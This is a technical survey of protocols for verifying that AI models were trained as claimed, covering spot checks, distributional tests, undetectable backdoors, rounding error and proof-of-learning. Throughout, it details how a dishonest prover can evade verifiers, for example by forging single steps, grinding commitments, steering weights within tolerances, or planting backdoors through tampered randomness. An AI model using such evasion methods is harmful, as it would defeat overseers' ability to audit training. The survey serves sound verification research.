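A spot check can have an error probability as small as a cryptographic proof's if the prover forged a large enough fraction of the steps. If the prover forged 1% of a million steps, 8,828 checks reduce its chance of escaping detection to 2^−128, the level that designers of proof systems aim for, and the verifier replays less than 1% of the run. But a prover who forged only one step escapes the same checks 99.1% of the time. Anyone who quotes an error probability for a spot check therefore has to specify f, the fraction of steps forged.

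The formula counts forged steps, regardless of how much each one changed. Xia and colleagues point out that the steps after a false state can all follow from it correctly. If a prover swaps in weights from another run at one step and continues honestly from there, only that step counts as forged.

### Conditions for the formula

The formula assumes that the set of forged steps is fixed before the draw, so the prover must commit to the whole transcript first. Any weakness in the commitment also weakens the guarantee. The bound that Liu and Sharma prove for the final checkpoint has a sampling term, which shrinks as the verifier checks more values, and a negligible term for the possibility that the prover breaks the cryptography.

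The prover must also be unable to predict or influence the draw. In the design by Nguyen and colleagues, the prover commits at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), so it can delete most of the old checkpoints. If the verifier also announces its draws after each epoch, the prover can count them. Once the verifier has announced all k, the prover knows that the rest of the run will not be checked and can fabricate it without being caught.

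Deriving the draw from a hash of the prover's own commitment would be a worse mistake. The prover could then try new commitments until the draw misses every forged step, as in grinding a Fiat–Shamir proof. If 1% of the steps are forged, 299 checks miss them all about one time in twenty, so the prover would need about twenty attempts on average. Xia and colleagues propose combining the commitment with a random value that a public service publishes afterwards. They add that this fails if the prover can prepare several commitments and choose among them after the value is published.

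The formula further assumes that the verifier always recognises a forged step when it draws one. If a replay exposes a forged step only with probability d, the catch probability becomes

1 − (1 − f·d)^k

With f = 1% and d = 1/2, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299. If the forgery stays within the tolerance for numerical noise, d is zero and no number of checks will detect it.

In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier once drew a partly fabricated stretch and passed it. The prover had fabricated 10%, 30% or 50% of the training in each run, and the verifier drew ten stretches of 50 steps per run. By the formula, at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of these runs should pass. The actual figures were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero, depending on the type of network. The highest came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of the 22, no draw had landed on a fabricated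 stretch, which was bad luck and fits the theory. In the other run, the verifier drew a stretch in which the prover had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The discrepancy was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that the recorded weights had not moved at all, and the stretch passed because the tolerance for that network was 0.65.

Finally, the random draw has to cover every place where the prover could put something false. Dallachiesa and colleagues give the example of a solver that adds up a list of prime numbers. A verifier who rechecks random primes will catch a solver that skipped some of them, but every check will pass if the solver computes the primes correctly and then reports the wrong total. The protocol of Nguyen and colleagues has a similar gap, which they acknowledge. It does not require the committed stretches to join up into one run that ends at the submitted model, so a prover could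 commit to an honest run and submit a different model. Comparing the hashes at the joins would close the gap with almost no extra work.

### When a small departure matters

Whether these numbers are good enough depends on the claim. Suppose a customer has paid for a million training steps and wants to check that the provider ran them. Skipping one step saves the provider only a millionth of the work. To save a tenth, it would have to forge about a tenth of the steps, and 29 checks would probably catch it, unless it can produce steps that survive a replay with much less computation. Spot checks therefore suit a claim that the prover did *at least* a certain amount of computation, because the forgeries they are likely to miss are too few to save much.

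A claim that certain data was never used is different, because a single step can make it false. A batch of four million tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold about thirty full-length books. A prover who trained on them in one step and declared another batch in the transcript would pass 299 checks with probability 99.97%. The prover could also train on the forbidden data off the record for as long as it likes and enter the result as one forged step. Even in the short training runs that Nguyen and colleagues used in their experiments, someone who tampers with one stretch of 50 steps, for example to plant a backdoor, would be caught only 1.5–12% of the time.

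The same trick defeats a spot check of a claim that the prover used *at most* a certain amount of computation, since one forged step can hide any amount of extra training. Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data and verifying computing workloads as separate open problems. For random replays, it is better to separate claims that would stay nearly true if a few steps were false from claims that one false step can make entirely false. The first group includes claims that the prover used at least a certain amount of computation, and the second includes claims that it didn't use certain data or didn't exceed a certain amount of computation.

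### How a distributional test works

A verifier without access to checkpoints cannot replay the training. It may still have the finished model, or summary figures that the prover recorded during training, and can test whether these look like the result of honest training.

The *null hypothesis*, the assumption being tested, is that the prover trained as stated. The verifier computes a score from the evidence and rejects this hypothesis if the score lies beyond a *threshold*, which the verifier sets so that honest runs are rarely rejected. A score within the threshold means only that the evidence is compatible with honest training.

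Suppose the scores of honest runs form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and cheating moves the centre of the curve upwards. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false alarm rate of 5%, and a threshold of 2.33 gives 1%. The detection power is then:

| How far the cheating moves the score | Power with 5% false alarms | Power with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
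| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1.3% |

Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more cheating, unless the verifier finds a better score or more evidence. As the departure shrinks, the power falls towards the false alarm rate, where the test rejects cheaters only as often as honest provers. Averaging over n independent observations makes the same shift √n times as large relative to the noise, so 900 observations would turn the 0.1 in the last row into a 3. But a verifier checking one large training run rarely has 900 independent copies of it.

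One score used by Nguyen and colleagues shows the dependence on size in a real test. It measures how far the entries of a gradient point in a common direction by dividing the square of their average by the average of their squares. If a cheating prover flips the sign of each entry with probability s, an entry g has an expected value of (1 − s)g − s·g = (1 − 2s)g. The average shrinks by the factor 1 − 2s while the squares stay the same, so the score falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Flipping 10% of the entries leaves 64% of the score, and flipping 30% leaves 16%.

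Their verifier rejects a run if its score is below 40% of the score of the verifier's own reference run. By the formula, this threshold catches runs with more than about 14–18% of the entries flipped, depending on the network. In the experiments, the test caught every run with 30% or 50% of the entries flipped. When 10% were flipped, it caught 29% of the runs on one of the three types of network and none on the other two.

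### Forgeries that nobody has tried

The power of a distributional test also depends on the kind of cheating, and there is usually no formula for calculating it. Nguyen and colleagues had their forger stop training early and fill in the rest of the record with slightly altered figures from its last genuine epoch. They then tried three general-purpose anomaly detectors. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, each detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of these detectors had distinguished runs with falsified labels from honest ones 98–100% of the time on two of the networks, so the results for falsified labels alone would have been a poor guide to its power against this other kind of cheating.

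A test's record against past attacks does not limit how often it will miss future ones, because nobody can draw a random sample of the forgeries that future provers will attempt. Suppose a test catches all 299 forgeries that its designers try. If those 299 were a random sample, the spot-check formula would apply, and a test that missed 1% or more of forgeries would have had less than a 5% chance of catching them all. In a spot check, the prover commits to its forged steps before the verifier chooses which steps to check. A published test is fixed first, so the prover can read how it works, run it in private, and adjust the forgery until it passes.

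False alarm rates are easier to estimate because honest provers do not adapt to the test, but a good estimate still requires enough honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues tuned their test to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. When they applied it with a new reference run, it rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs on the three types of network, mostly because one reference run for each type was unusual.

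Some designs use a distributional score to decide where to spot-check. Xia and colleagues spend about four fifths of their checks on the 15% of steps with the most unusual reported figures and draw the rest from the remaining steps. For 200-step runs with five tampered steps, they calculated how many checks it takes to hit a tampered step with 90% probability. Uniform draws need 74 checks. Guided draws needed 19 when the provider had quadrupled the learning rate in the tampered steps, but 92 in two runs out of three when the provider had skipped the updates, because skipped updates mostly did not look unusual. If a provider reports figures that look normal, the verifier can rely only on the fifth of the checks drawn from the remaining steps, so guided checking gives a weaker guarantee than uniform checking against cheating that the score does not flag.

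### Changes that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some changes to a model, better tests cannot solve the problem of unknown forgeries. The paper studies a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key change a classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. It calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For every efficient test, including those not yet invented, the statistical power exceeds the false alarm rate by at most a negligible amount.

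They prove two main versions. The first applies to any training procedure, but only against tests that query the model without looking inside it. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The second covers a specific training method for networks with a single hidden layer, and it holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.

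Measuring a model's accuracy on randomly chosen examples does not help detect these backdoors. This is a spot check of the model's behaviour, so f in the catch-probability formula is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor acts, which is practically zero.

The theorem concerns tests of the finished model, so it does not limit a verifier who checks the training. However, in the version of the attack that withstands full inspection, the prover runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a verifier who checked a proof that every step was correct would still accept the run. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the verifier must supply the randomness, have the prover show that it sampled the numbers properly, or have several servers generate them jointly. They leave open the case where the prover also contributes the expertise,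 and so designs the training, which they regard as considerably harder.

How much this matters for large models is uncertain. The 2022 paper describes the result for fully inspected models as a proof of concept, since practical networks are optimised at length after their random start, which might remove the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the key in one of the 2022 constructions is less useful than it seems, because someone without it can find even stronger manipulations. It also extends the negative result by showing that, for a restricted class of deep networks, some changes are nearly undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power.

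Another reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the hidden trigger, a defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger by the same procedure. This helps only defenders who already have examples of the trigger, and it does not cover changes made through the random numbers or directly in the weights.

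*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The proofs assume that the correct answers nearly follow a sufficiently simple rule, such as a linear function, but don't require trusting the model. Such a defense would protect a customer who only wants a safe model, but a verifier would not learn from it whether the prover had cheated.

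## Rounding error and the limits of exact checking

Exact proofs assume that an honest computation has only one correct result, and replays work best when it does. Training on real hardware doesn't quite meet this condition, because two machines can correctly run the same training step on the same data and get slightly different weights.

### Why honest repetitions disagree

Computers store most of the numbers in training in a *floating-point* format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 10^8, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Under the format's rules, (10^8 + 1) - 10^8 therefore gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 10^8, while (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 gives 1.

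Each entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and the order in which the hardware adds them can vary. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), trace this to how GPUs, the chips that do most training, split a sum among many parallel threads and then combine the partial sums. The split depends on the number of computing units, which differs between types of GPU. Memory delays can also change the order. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software version, the same random seed and deterministic library settings. Its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%, and the three versions gave different scores to the same test image.

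A difference of one bit produces an unrelated hash, so a verifier who compares only hashes cannot distinguish rounding noise from fabricated weights. Rounding can also make Freivalds' check of a matrix product reject an honest result. Suppose a machine keeps two significant decimal digits, and let A and B be the single numbers 1.6 and 1.4. The exact product is 2.24, so an honest machine outputs C = 2.2. The verifier picks r = 3 and compares Cr with A(Br). It computes Cr = 6.6 and Br = 4.2, then A(Br) = 1.6 · 4.2 = 6.72, which rounds to 6.7. The two values differ, so it rejects an honest prover. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), give this as the reason Freivalds' check does not work directly on the arithmetic of training.

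### Forcing identical results

One solution is to make the hardware add in a fixed order, so that a repetition matches the original bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured what this costs for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs:

| Length of each training text (tokens) | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
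| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time comes from computing gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. On its own, this operation takes 23–82% longer in deterministic mode, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Using one fixed method for matrix multiplication adds about 0.8%, and communication between the chips adds almost nothing.

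The measured setup is relatively easy. Large training runs often use *tensor parallelism*, in which several chips share each matrix product and must add up their partial results in every layer. On the hardware that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested, the fast way to do this within one machine is not deterministic for messages above 128 MB. The two deterministic settings they found reduce communication speed by 64% and 89%. They estimate that even the first could make a training step 6–10% longer, and propose writing a special program for this operation to avoid most of the slowdown.

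Results also differ between types of GPU, because each type has its own order of addition and its own treatment of rounding and very small numbers. Fixing the order on one type does not reproduce the results of another, so the verifier needs the same type of chip as the prover. This may be a problem if an audit takes place years after the run.

Srivastava and colleagues found a way around this for small models. The trainer and the auditor both compute in a higher precision than the model needs and round after each intermediate operation, which removes most of the noise. Their rounded results differ only when the unrounded ones lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both round to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 becomes 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

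However, the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who gets 2.9999 and also rounds down would end up with 2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its value is far enough from the rounded one. With this method, Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly across the three GPU types, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Because a dishonest trainer could use the log to push values up or down, the auditor should follow it only where the auditor's own value is also near a rounding boundary.

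Even a fully deterministic program will not always give the same result, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours. In an exact check, each one makes an honest step look false. If the verifier excuses these errors, a dishonest prover can try to pass off deliberate changes as chip errors, since a single error looks the same as a single deliberate change.

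### Proving a fixed-point version

Most cryptographic proof systems for machine learning avoid floating-point arithmetic and use *fixed-point* numbers, which are whole multiples of a small unit such as 1/65,536. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, and they fit into a finite field if the field is large enough. Products have to be rounded to a multiple of the unit, but the description of the computation can specify exactly how.

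The resulting proof has the full all-or-nothing guarantee, but it covers a fixed-point computation that the GPU did not run. If the fixed-point unit is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015, an update of 0.000005 rounds to zero. Ten thousand such updates in the same direction would move a weight by 0.05 in exact arithmetic, and by nearly as much in single precision if the weight starts near 0.02, but they leave the fixed-point weight unchanged. A smaller unit reduces this effect but makes the numbers longer, so the proof takes more computation.

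Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this substitution for proofs about a model's answers, but not for training, where the aim is to show that the GPUs carried out particular operations. Their objection is right if the developer trains in floating point, releases those weights, and proves a separate fixed-point run. The proof then establishes nothing about the released weights unless someone also shows that the two runs produced similar weights. The objection is less convincing if the developer releases the fixed-point weights, since the proof then covers the computation that produced them.

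Another option is to prove the floating-point computation itself by writing its rounding rules as equations between whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and the addition that follows it, or about 5 × 10^13 equations for one matrix product in a model with 405 billion weights. They consider this beyond current proof systems, so their design proves only randomly chosen entries of each product. The proof of each chosen entry is exact, but errors in the other entries can go undetected.

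The problem would disappear if developers trained models using whole numbers from the start. Current chips can multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add the products into 32-bit totals, and Freivalds' check works directly on this arithmetic. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that no frontier model is trained entirely this way.

### What a tolerance allows

A verifier can also replay a step in ordinary arithmetic and accept any result within a tolerance. Proof-of-learning, the replay scheme of Jia and colleagues, limits the distance between recorded and replayed weights. This approach requires no changes to the hardware or the training program, but a dishonest prover can submit incorrect results that fall within the tolerance.

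Suppose the verifier allows each weight to differ by 0.001 per step, and a run has 10,000 steps. If honest noise moves a weight by 0.001 in a random direction each time, most of these movements cancel. The typical total is

0.001 · √10,000 = 0.1

A dishonest prover can instead move the weight by 0.001 in the same direction at every step, and the total is then

0.001 · 10,000 = 10

Each of these steps passes because the replay starts from the state the prover recorded, which already contains the earlier changes. The prover would pass even if the verifier replayed all 10,000 steps. Over a run of n steps, steering has an advantage of √n over random noise.

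These figures hold only if training neither enlarges nor shrinks existing differences. If each step enlarged them by 0.1%, the steered total would be about 22,000 instead of 10. If each step shrank them by 0.1%, the total would level off at about 1. A verifier therefore cannot use a per-step tolerance to limit the error in the final model without also knowing how differences grow during training.

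The tolerance also has to be small compared with the weight changes that training produces. If an honest step would move no weight by more than 0.0001, a verifier with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept a record in which the weights didn't move at all. The prover could skip the step or train on different data without being caught. Replaying a longer stretch of training helps if the honest updates add up faster than the noise.

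A verifier could try to detect steering by comparing the differences from several replayed steps. Differences caused by random noise should point in unrelated directions, whereas those caused by a prover pushing the weights towards a target would share a direction. But this is a distributional test, and a prover who knows about it can vary the pushes.

### Sum-check with approximate numbers

The newest approach lets both the prover and the verifier compute approximately, and tries to prove a bound on the total error that holds whatever strategy the prover uses. Exact sum-check reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one value at a random point. It can't be adapted to approximate computation just by accepting near misses, because the random numbers can turn a difference of 1 into any other element of the finite field.

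Bitan and colleagues therefore use real or complex numbers, for which distance is meaningful, in the protocol they presented at the Eurocrypt conference in May 2026. The rounds are the same, but the verifier accepts if the two sides of each equation differ by at most a small amount. But this tolerance lets a prover make a false claim gradually less false.

In the earlier sum-check example, the true total was 12 and the prover claimed 13. The false polynomials it sent differed from the true ones by X, then 2X, then 6X, so each round multiplied the error by the verifier's random number. Modulo 101, the prover passes only if one of these numbers is 0. If the verifier instead draws real numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, each round shrinks the error, and after three rounds the initial error of 1 has become r1 · r2 · r3. If the verifier's last comparison allows a difference of 0.01, the prover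 passes with a probability of about 16%, compared with 1% if there were only one round.

When a check tolerates rounding error, a cheating prover can pass wherever the polynomial is small, so counting its zeros is no longer enough to prove soundness. Bitan and colleagues use theorems that limit how often a polynomial can be small if it is large somewhere. The limit depends on the degree. Between 0 and 1, for example, X is below 0.01 on 1% of the interval, while X² is below 0.01 on 10%.

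Let δ be the tolerance in the verifier's first comparison (later ones are stricter) and Δ the error in the prover's initial claim. For a polynomial with v variables and degree d in each, the probability of accepting the claim is at most

v·d/|S| + 2^v · ((v + 1)·δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where |S| is the number of values from which the verifier draws, and c is about 2d for complex numbers and 3d for real ones. The first term is the bound for exact sum-check. The second covers a prover who shrinks its error, and it falls as Δ grows relative to δ. With complex numbers and d = 2, c is about 4, so an error 16 times as large halves this term.

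The factor 2^v makes the protocol demanding. Bitan and colleagues consider a claim that the products of matching entries in two lists of 2^30 numbers add up to nearly zero. Their bound requires Δ to be 2^111 (about 10^33) times δ to catch a false claim even half the time. For a soundness error below 2^−30, the factor is 2^227. An honest prover has to meet the smaller tolerance, so it must carry many more digits than the final claim needs. Bitan and colleagues note that two additional 64-bit words can hold the extra 111 bits. But training chips usually multiply numbers with 8 significant bits and add in single precision, so their results would be far too coarse for this protocol.

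Gradual cheating is also a problem for the Fiat–Shamir method, because a prover can grind each round separately until its error has shrunk enough. Bitan and colleagues describe a cheating strategy that comes close to the general bound. In the example with a soundness error below 2^−30, the single-round bound is about 0.15, so a prover might need only about seven attempts per round. A non-interactive version would therefore need much higher precision or other protection.

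### From one sum to a whole circuit

A training step consists of many operations that use each other's results, so a proof of one sum is not enough. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to circuits whose gates each add or multiply two values from the previous layer. The proof starts with the claimed output and uses sum-check to reduce it to claims about two values in the previous layer. The verifier combines these into a single claim and repeats the process until it reaches the inputs, which it can check itself.

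Combining the claims must not let their errors cancel. If the two claimed values have errors e_a and e_b, the verifier draws a random complex number λ of absolute value 1, and the combined claim has error e_a + λ·e_b. The prover must state both values before it learns λ, so it can't choose errors that cancel for that λ. Das and colleagues take all random numbers and evaluation points in their protocol from the complex unit circle, where they can bound the probability that a large error becomes small.

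The guarantee uses two thresholds, Δ0 and a larger one, Δ. Let C(x) be the circuit's output on input x without rounding, and let y be the prover's claimed output.

- If |y − C(x)| is at most Δ0, the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If |y − C(x)| is greater than Δ, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has.

The theorem gives no guarantee for errors between Δ0 and Δ. In that range, the check may reject an honest prover whose arithmetic was too coarse or accept a dishonest one. Both thresholds are measured from the exact result, so a GPU that worked exactly as designed can still produce an error above Δ0, or even above Δ.

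The gap has to cover the error that a prover could remove in every layer. Das and colleagues prove that the gap is sufficient if the logarithm of Δ/Δ0 grows in proportion to the circuit's depth, up to a logarithmic factor, so the ratio can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer added 20 bits to the logarithm, for example, ten layers would need a ratio of 2^200 and a hundred layers 2^2,000. They do not prove that the gap must be this large, so a better protocol or analysis might reduce it.

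A training run is a very deep circuit, since each step uses the weights from the step before. Proving a million steps as one circuit would require an enormous number of digits under this bound. The prover could prove each step separately, but then each proof would allow an error of up to Δ in the recorded weights, and a dishonest prover could push these errors in the same direction. With Δ = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the total error could again reach 10, even though every step has a proof.

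### Whether the guarantee is still all-or-nothing

The protocol of Das and colleagues gives an all-or-nothing guarantee that y lies within Δ of the exact output. The same ε applies whether y is just beyond Δ or completely invented.

A prover can pass the check without carrying out the computation exactly as described. A prover who skips one batch may end up with weights within Δ of the correct ones and pass every time. This might be acceptable to a customer who only wants a result of a certain accuracy. It is a serious weakness when the prover claims that certain data was never used, because training on one forbidden batch may move the weights by less than Δ.

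Bitan and colleagues point out that if a prover can control the direction of the error in each operation, someone has to work out how much those errors can change the result. They expect this to be manageable for well-behaved computations but call it an inherent challenge for proofs about machine learning. Even a firm bound on the error in the weights would not settle how the model behaves, since models with slightly different weights can give different answers on some inputs. To use such a proof to support a claim about behaviour, a verifier would need a separate argument that no model within that bound does what the rule forbids.

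## Training checked by replay and by memorization tests

A verifier who has a training transcript can replay parts of it, or search the saved checkpoints for traces of the declared data. Replay came first, with proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 mainly as a defence against model theft. The model's owner keeps a record of the training, and a thief who has only the finished weights should need to do at least as much work as training takes to produce such a record.

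### Proof-of-learning

The prover logs the weights every k steps. For every step, it also logs which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents anyone else from copying the record and claiming to have been first. If the data is private, the prover can withhold it until the verifier asks for it. The hashes then stop the prover from inventing data that fits.

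The verifier first checks the initial weights, because a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer to check whether the weights plausibly come from the stated initial distribution. In the experiments, the test rejected one network's weights after seven training steps on average and another's after one, when both networks still classified images little better than chance. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning.

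Next comes the replay. The verifier loads the recorded weights W_t, runs the k logged steps, and compares its result W′_{t+k} with the recorded W_{t+k}. It accepts the segment if the distance between them is at most a threshold δ, which has to lie between two measured quantities:

largest reproduction error < δ < reference distance

The reproduction error is the distance between an honest record and its replay. The reference distance is the distance between two models that independent parties trained on the same data with the same architecture but different starting weights and batch orders.

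Jia and colleagues measured the replay error and the reference distance for two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which they trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. When they replayed ResNet-20 one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the reference distance. When they replayed the whole run from the same start with the same batches, the error was 95.5%, so hardware noise alone made the replayed model differ from the original almost as much as an unrelated model would. With one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, the error stayed well below the reference distance. Deterministic library settings reduced the error of the full replay to 57%, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. These settings did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

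A theorem in the same paper explains why long replays drift. If the noise at each step is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the run's entropy, a measure of how many paths it could have taken, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

To save computation, the verifier replays only the Q largest updates in each epoch. Honest training usually moves the weights by small amounts, so a forger who skips work has to cover the missing distance in larger updates. Jia and colleagues tested this on records that joined the beginning of a new run to the end of a stolen one. The join was about as long as the reference distance, far longer than any honest update, so a verifier would find it by replaying the largest update of each epoch, 200 steps in total. A verifier that replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390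 chance of finding it.

The rule therefore has no provable probability of catching a forgery, as random draws do, but it is much more likely to catch forgeries with a visible jump. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that a prover who knew Q might get around the rule, and suggested adding random checks.

With Q = 5 and 200 epochs, an honest prover has to pass all 1,000 replays. To keep false alarms rare over the whole audit, the verifier has to choose a large δ, which also makes forgery easier.

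The security argument depends on the conjecture that reconstructing a run backwards from its final weights takes at least as much computation as training did. Jia and colleagues said they knew of no way to prove this, but supported it with experiments that worked 50 steps backwards. For ResNet-20, replays of the resulting record were off by 4.8% of the reference distance, compared with 0.1% for an honest record, and the supposed starting weights failed the test for randomness. They concluded that forging a proof-of-learning takes at least as much computation as gradient descent. Researchers later forged transcripts that the scheme accepted, using a fraction of the computation needed for honest training.

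### What a proof of robustness would need

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes all seven designers of proof-of-learning, explained this failure in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They set out the premises that a mathematical proof of the method's security would need, and concluded that nobody can develop a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

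To judge a replay, the verifier must know how far noise can move an honest result from the record, and this distance can change during training. Suppose that honest replays differ from the record by up to 0.01 early in training and by up to 0.0001 late in training. A single threshold that accepts every honest replay must be at least 0.01, which is a hundred times looser than the late steps require. Proof-of-learning used a single threshold because it assumed that the noise has the same distribution at every step.

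Fang and colleagues prove that a best threshold exists for each step. They assume that the noise varies continuously, so that no single outcome has a positive probability. The probability that an honest update falls within a given radius of the average honest update is then zero at radius zero and rises towards 1 without jumps as the radius grows. For any required acceptance rate, say 99%, there is therefore a smallest radius at which the verifier accepts that share of honest updates. If forged updates also follow a known distribution, the same argument gives a largest radius at which the verifier accepts no more than a chosen share of forgeries. If this radius is smaller than the one needed for honest updates, no threshold can achieve both rates.

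The proof gives no way to calculate these radii. The radius for honest training depends on the prover's hardware and software and on the current weights. The radius for forgeries depends on their distribution, which a verifier cannot know because the forger chooses them. Settling whether the premise holds would require a model of how noise enters and spreads during training that is precise enough to give the tightest threshold at each step. Fang and colleagues leave open whether a forger could get past even that threshold.

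They do offer a partial improvement, which is to scale the threshold with the size of the update. Let g be the recorded update and g′ the replayed one. The verifier accepts if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This also limits the angle between the two updates. With α = 1, the difference is the shortest side of the triangle that g and g′ form, so the angle is less than 60°. With α = 0.1, the angle is less than 6°. Fang and colleagues report that α = 1 stopped every forgery known at the time, but do not claim it is optimal.

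Removing the noise would make this premise much easier to satisfy. If an honest replay matches bit for bit, the threshold is zero and the verifier needs no model of the noise. Fang and colleagues wrote that noise is always present. Their objection still holds for ordinary training, but later work on deterministic training and logged rounding has weakened it for provers who accept the overhead.

A verifier that replays only part of the record must also assume that the updates it replays are *representative*, which Fang and colleagues define as including at least one invalid update whenever the full record does. Checking a representative set is as good as checking every update. The set has to depend on the record, because a prover who knew a fixed set in advance could forge a step outside it. Choosing the largest updates does not produce a representative set, because this rule considers the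 size of each update in isolation. A better rule would have to use relationships in which some updates could not have occurred unless others were valid. Nobody knows how to find such relationships in the training of deep networks.

A verifier that checks randomly chosen steps does not need this premise, but it has some chance of missing forgeries.

The last premise is that knowing the final weights doesn't reduce the computation needed to forge a valid record. Any method that produces such a record from the dataset and the final weights must require at least as much expected computation as honest training. A valid record would pass even if the verifier replayed every step without noise.

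Whether the premise is true depends on how training paths relate to the weights they end at. In a problem with a single best solution, such as fitting a straight line by least squares, every honest run that trains for long enough reaches the same weights. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and many paths may lead to each. A forger would have to rediscover the original run if only one path led to the final weights, but if many do, someone who already knows those weights may be able to find one with little computation. Fang and colleagues describe the question as an open problem in learning theory.

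They prove two limited results about it. The first rules out relying on luck to save computation. Suppose the amount of computation in honest runs that end in the given weights has a standard deviation of 5% of the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of these runs use half the average or less. Someone who draws such runs at random would need at least 110 draws for a two-thirds chance of finding one. The second result is that, if the amount of computation varies little enough between honest runs, a method for finding records that take little computation would mostly produce records that honest training rarely produces. A verifier might be able to test for that.

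Experiments by Fang and colleagues support the same conclusion but don't prove it. When they trained ResNet-20 repeatedly and changed only the random choices, the final weights were about 71 units apart, although each model's weight vector had a length of only about 55. A forger who simply trains again will therefore not arrive at the stolen weights. They also tried several methods that use knowledge of the final weights, and none led to a practical attack on this premise. Settling the question would require either a proof that no method that takes little compute exists or a working example of one.

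Even a proof of this premise would be of limited use to a regulator, because it would not stop the kind of developer Shavit assumes, one who is willing to pay for a second, false training history.

### Replay methods of 2026

Recent replay schemes still set their tolerances by measurement. In the framework of Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier trains a reference model, replays segments of that run, and allows ten times the largest error it finds there. The error of a segment is the distance between the replayed and recorded end points, divided by the distance that the replay moved from the segment's start:

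e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the recorded start, w′ the recorded end and ŵ the replayed end. On their convolutional image classifier, this procedure gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84, depending on the run. At 0.84 a recorded end point can be wrong by most of the distance that the segment covered. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design records to pass a replay.

Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the verifier also has to train the reference model, so the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once. This would be impractical for a large model unless the verifier could reuse one calibration for many submissions.

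Su and colleagues divide a training run of N steps into intervals of s steps and store the weights and optimizer state only at the interval boundaries. A larger s requires less storage, but each replay is longer and noise has more time to build up.

*Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026) also proposes random audits. Liu and Sharma, who compare their own system with it, object that saving and replaying full checkpoints takes a lot of resources for both the prover and the verifier.

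### Proof-of-training-data

In 2023 Choi and colleagues defined a stricter goal than proof-of-learning, which they call proof-of-training-data. Let D* be the true dataset in its true order, M* the settings, J* the checkpoints and W* the final weights. A valid protocol satisfies two conditions:

Pr[the verifier accepts (D*, M*, J*, W*)] ≥ 1 − δ₁

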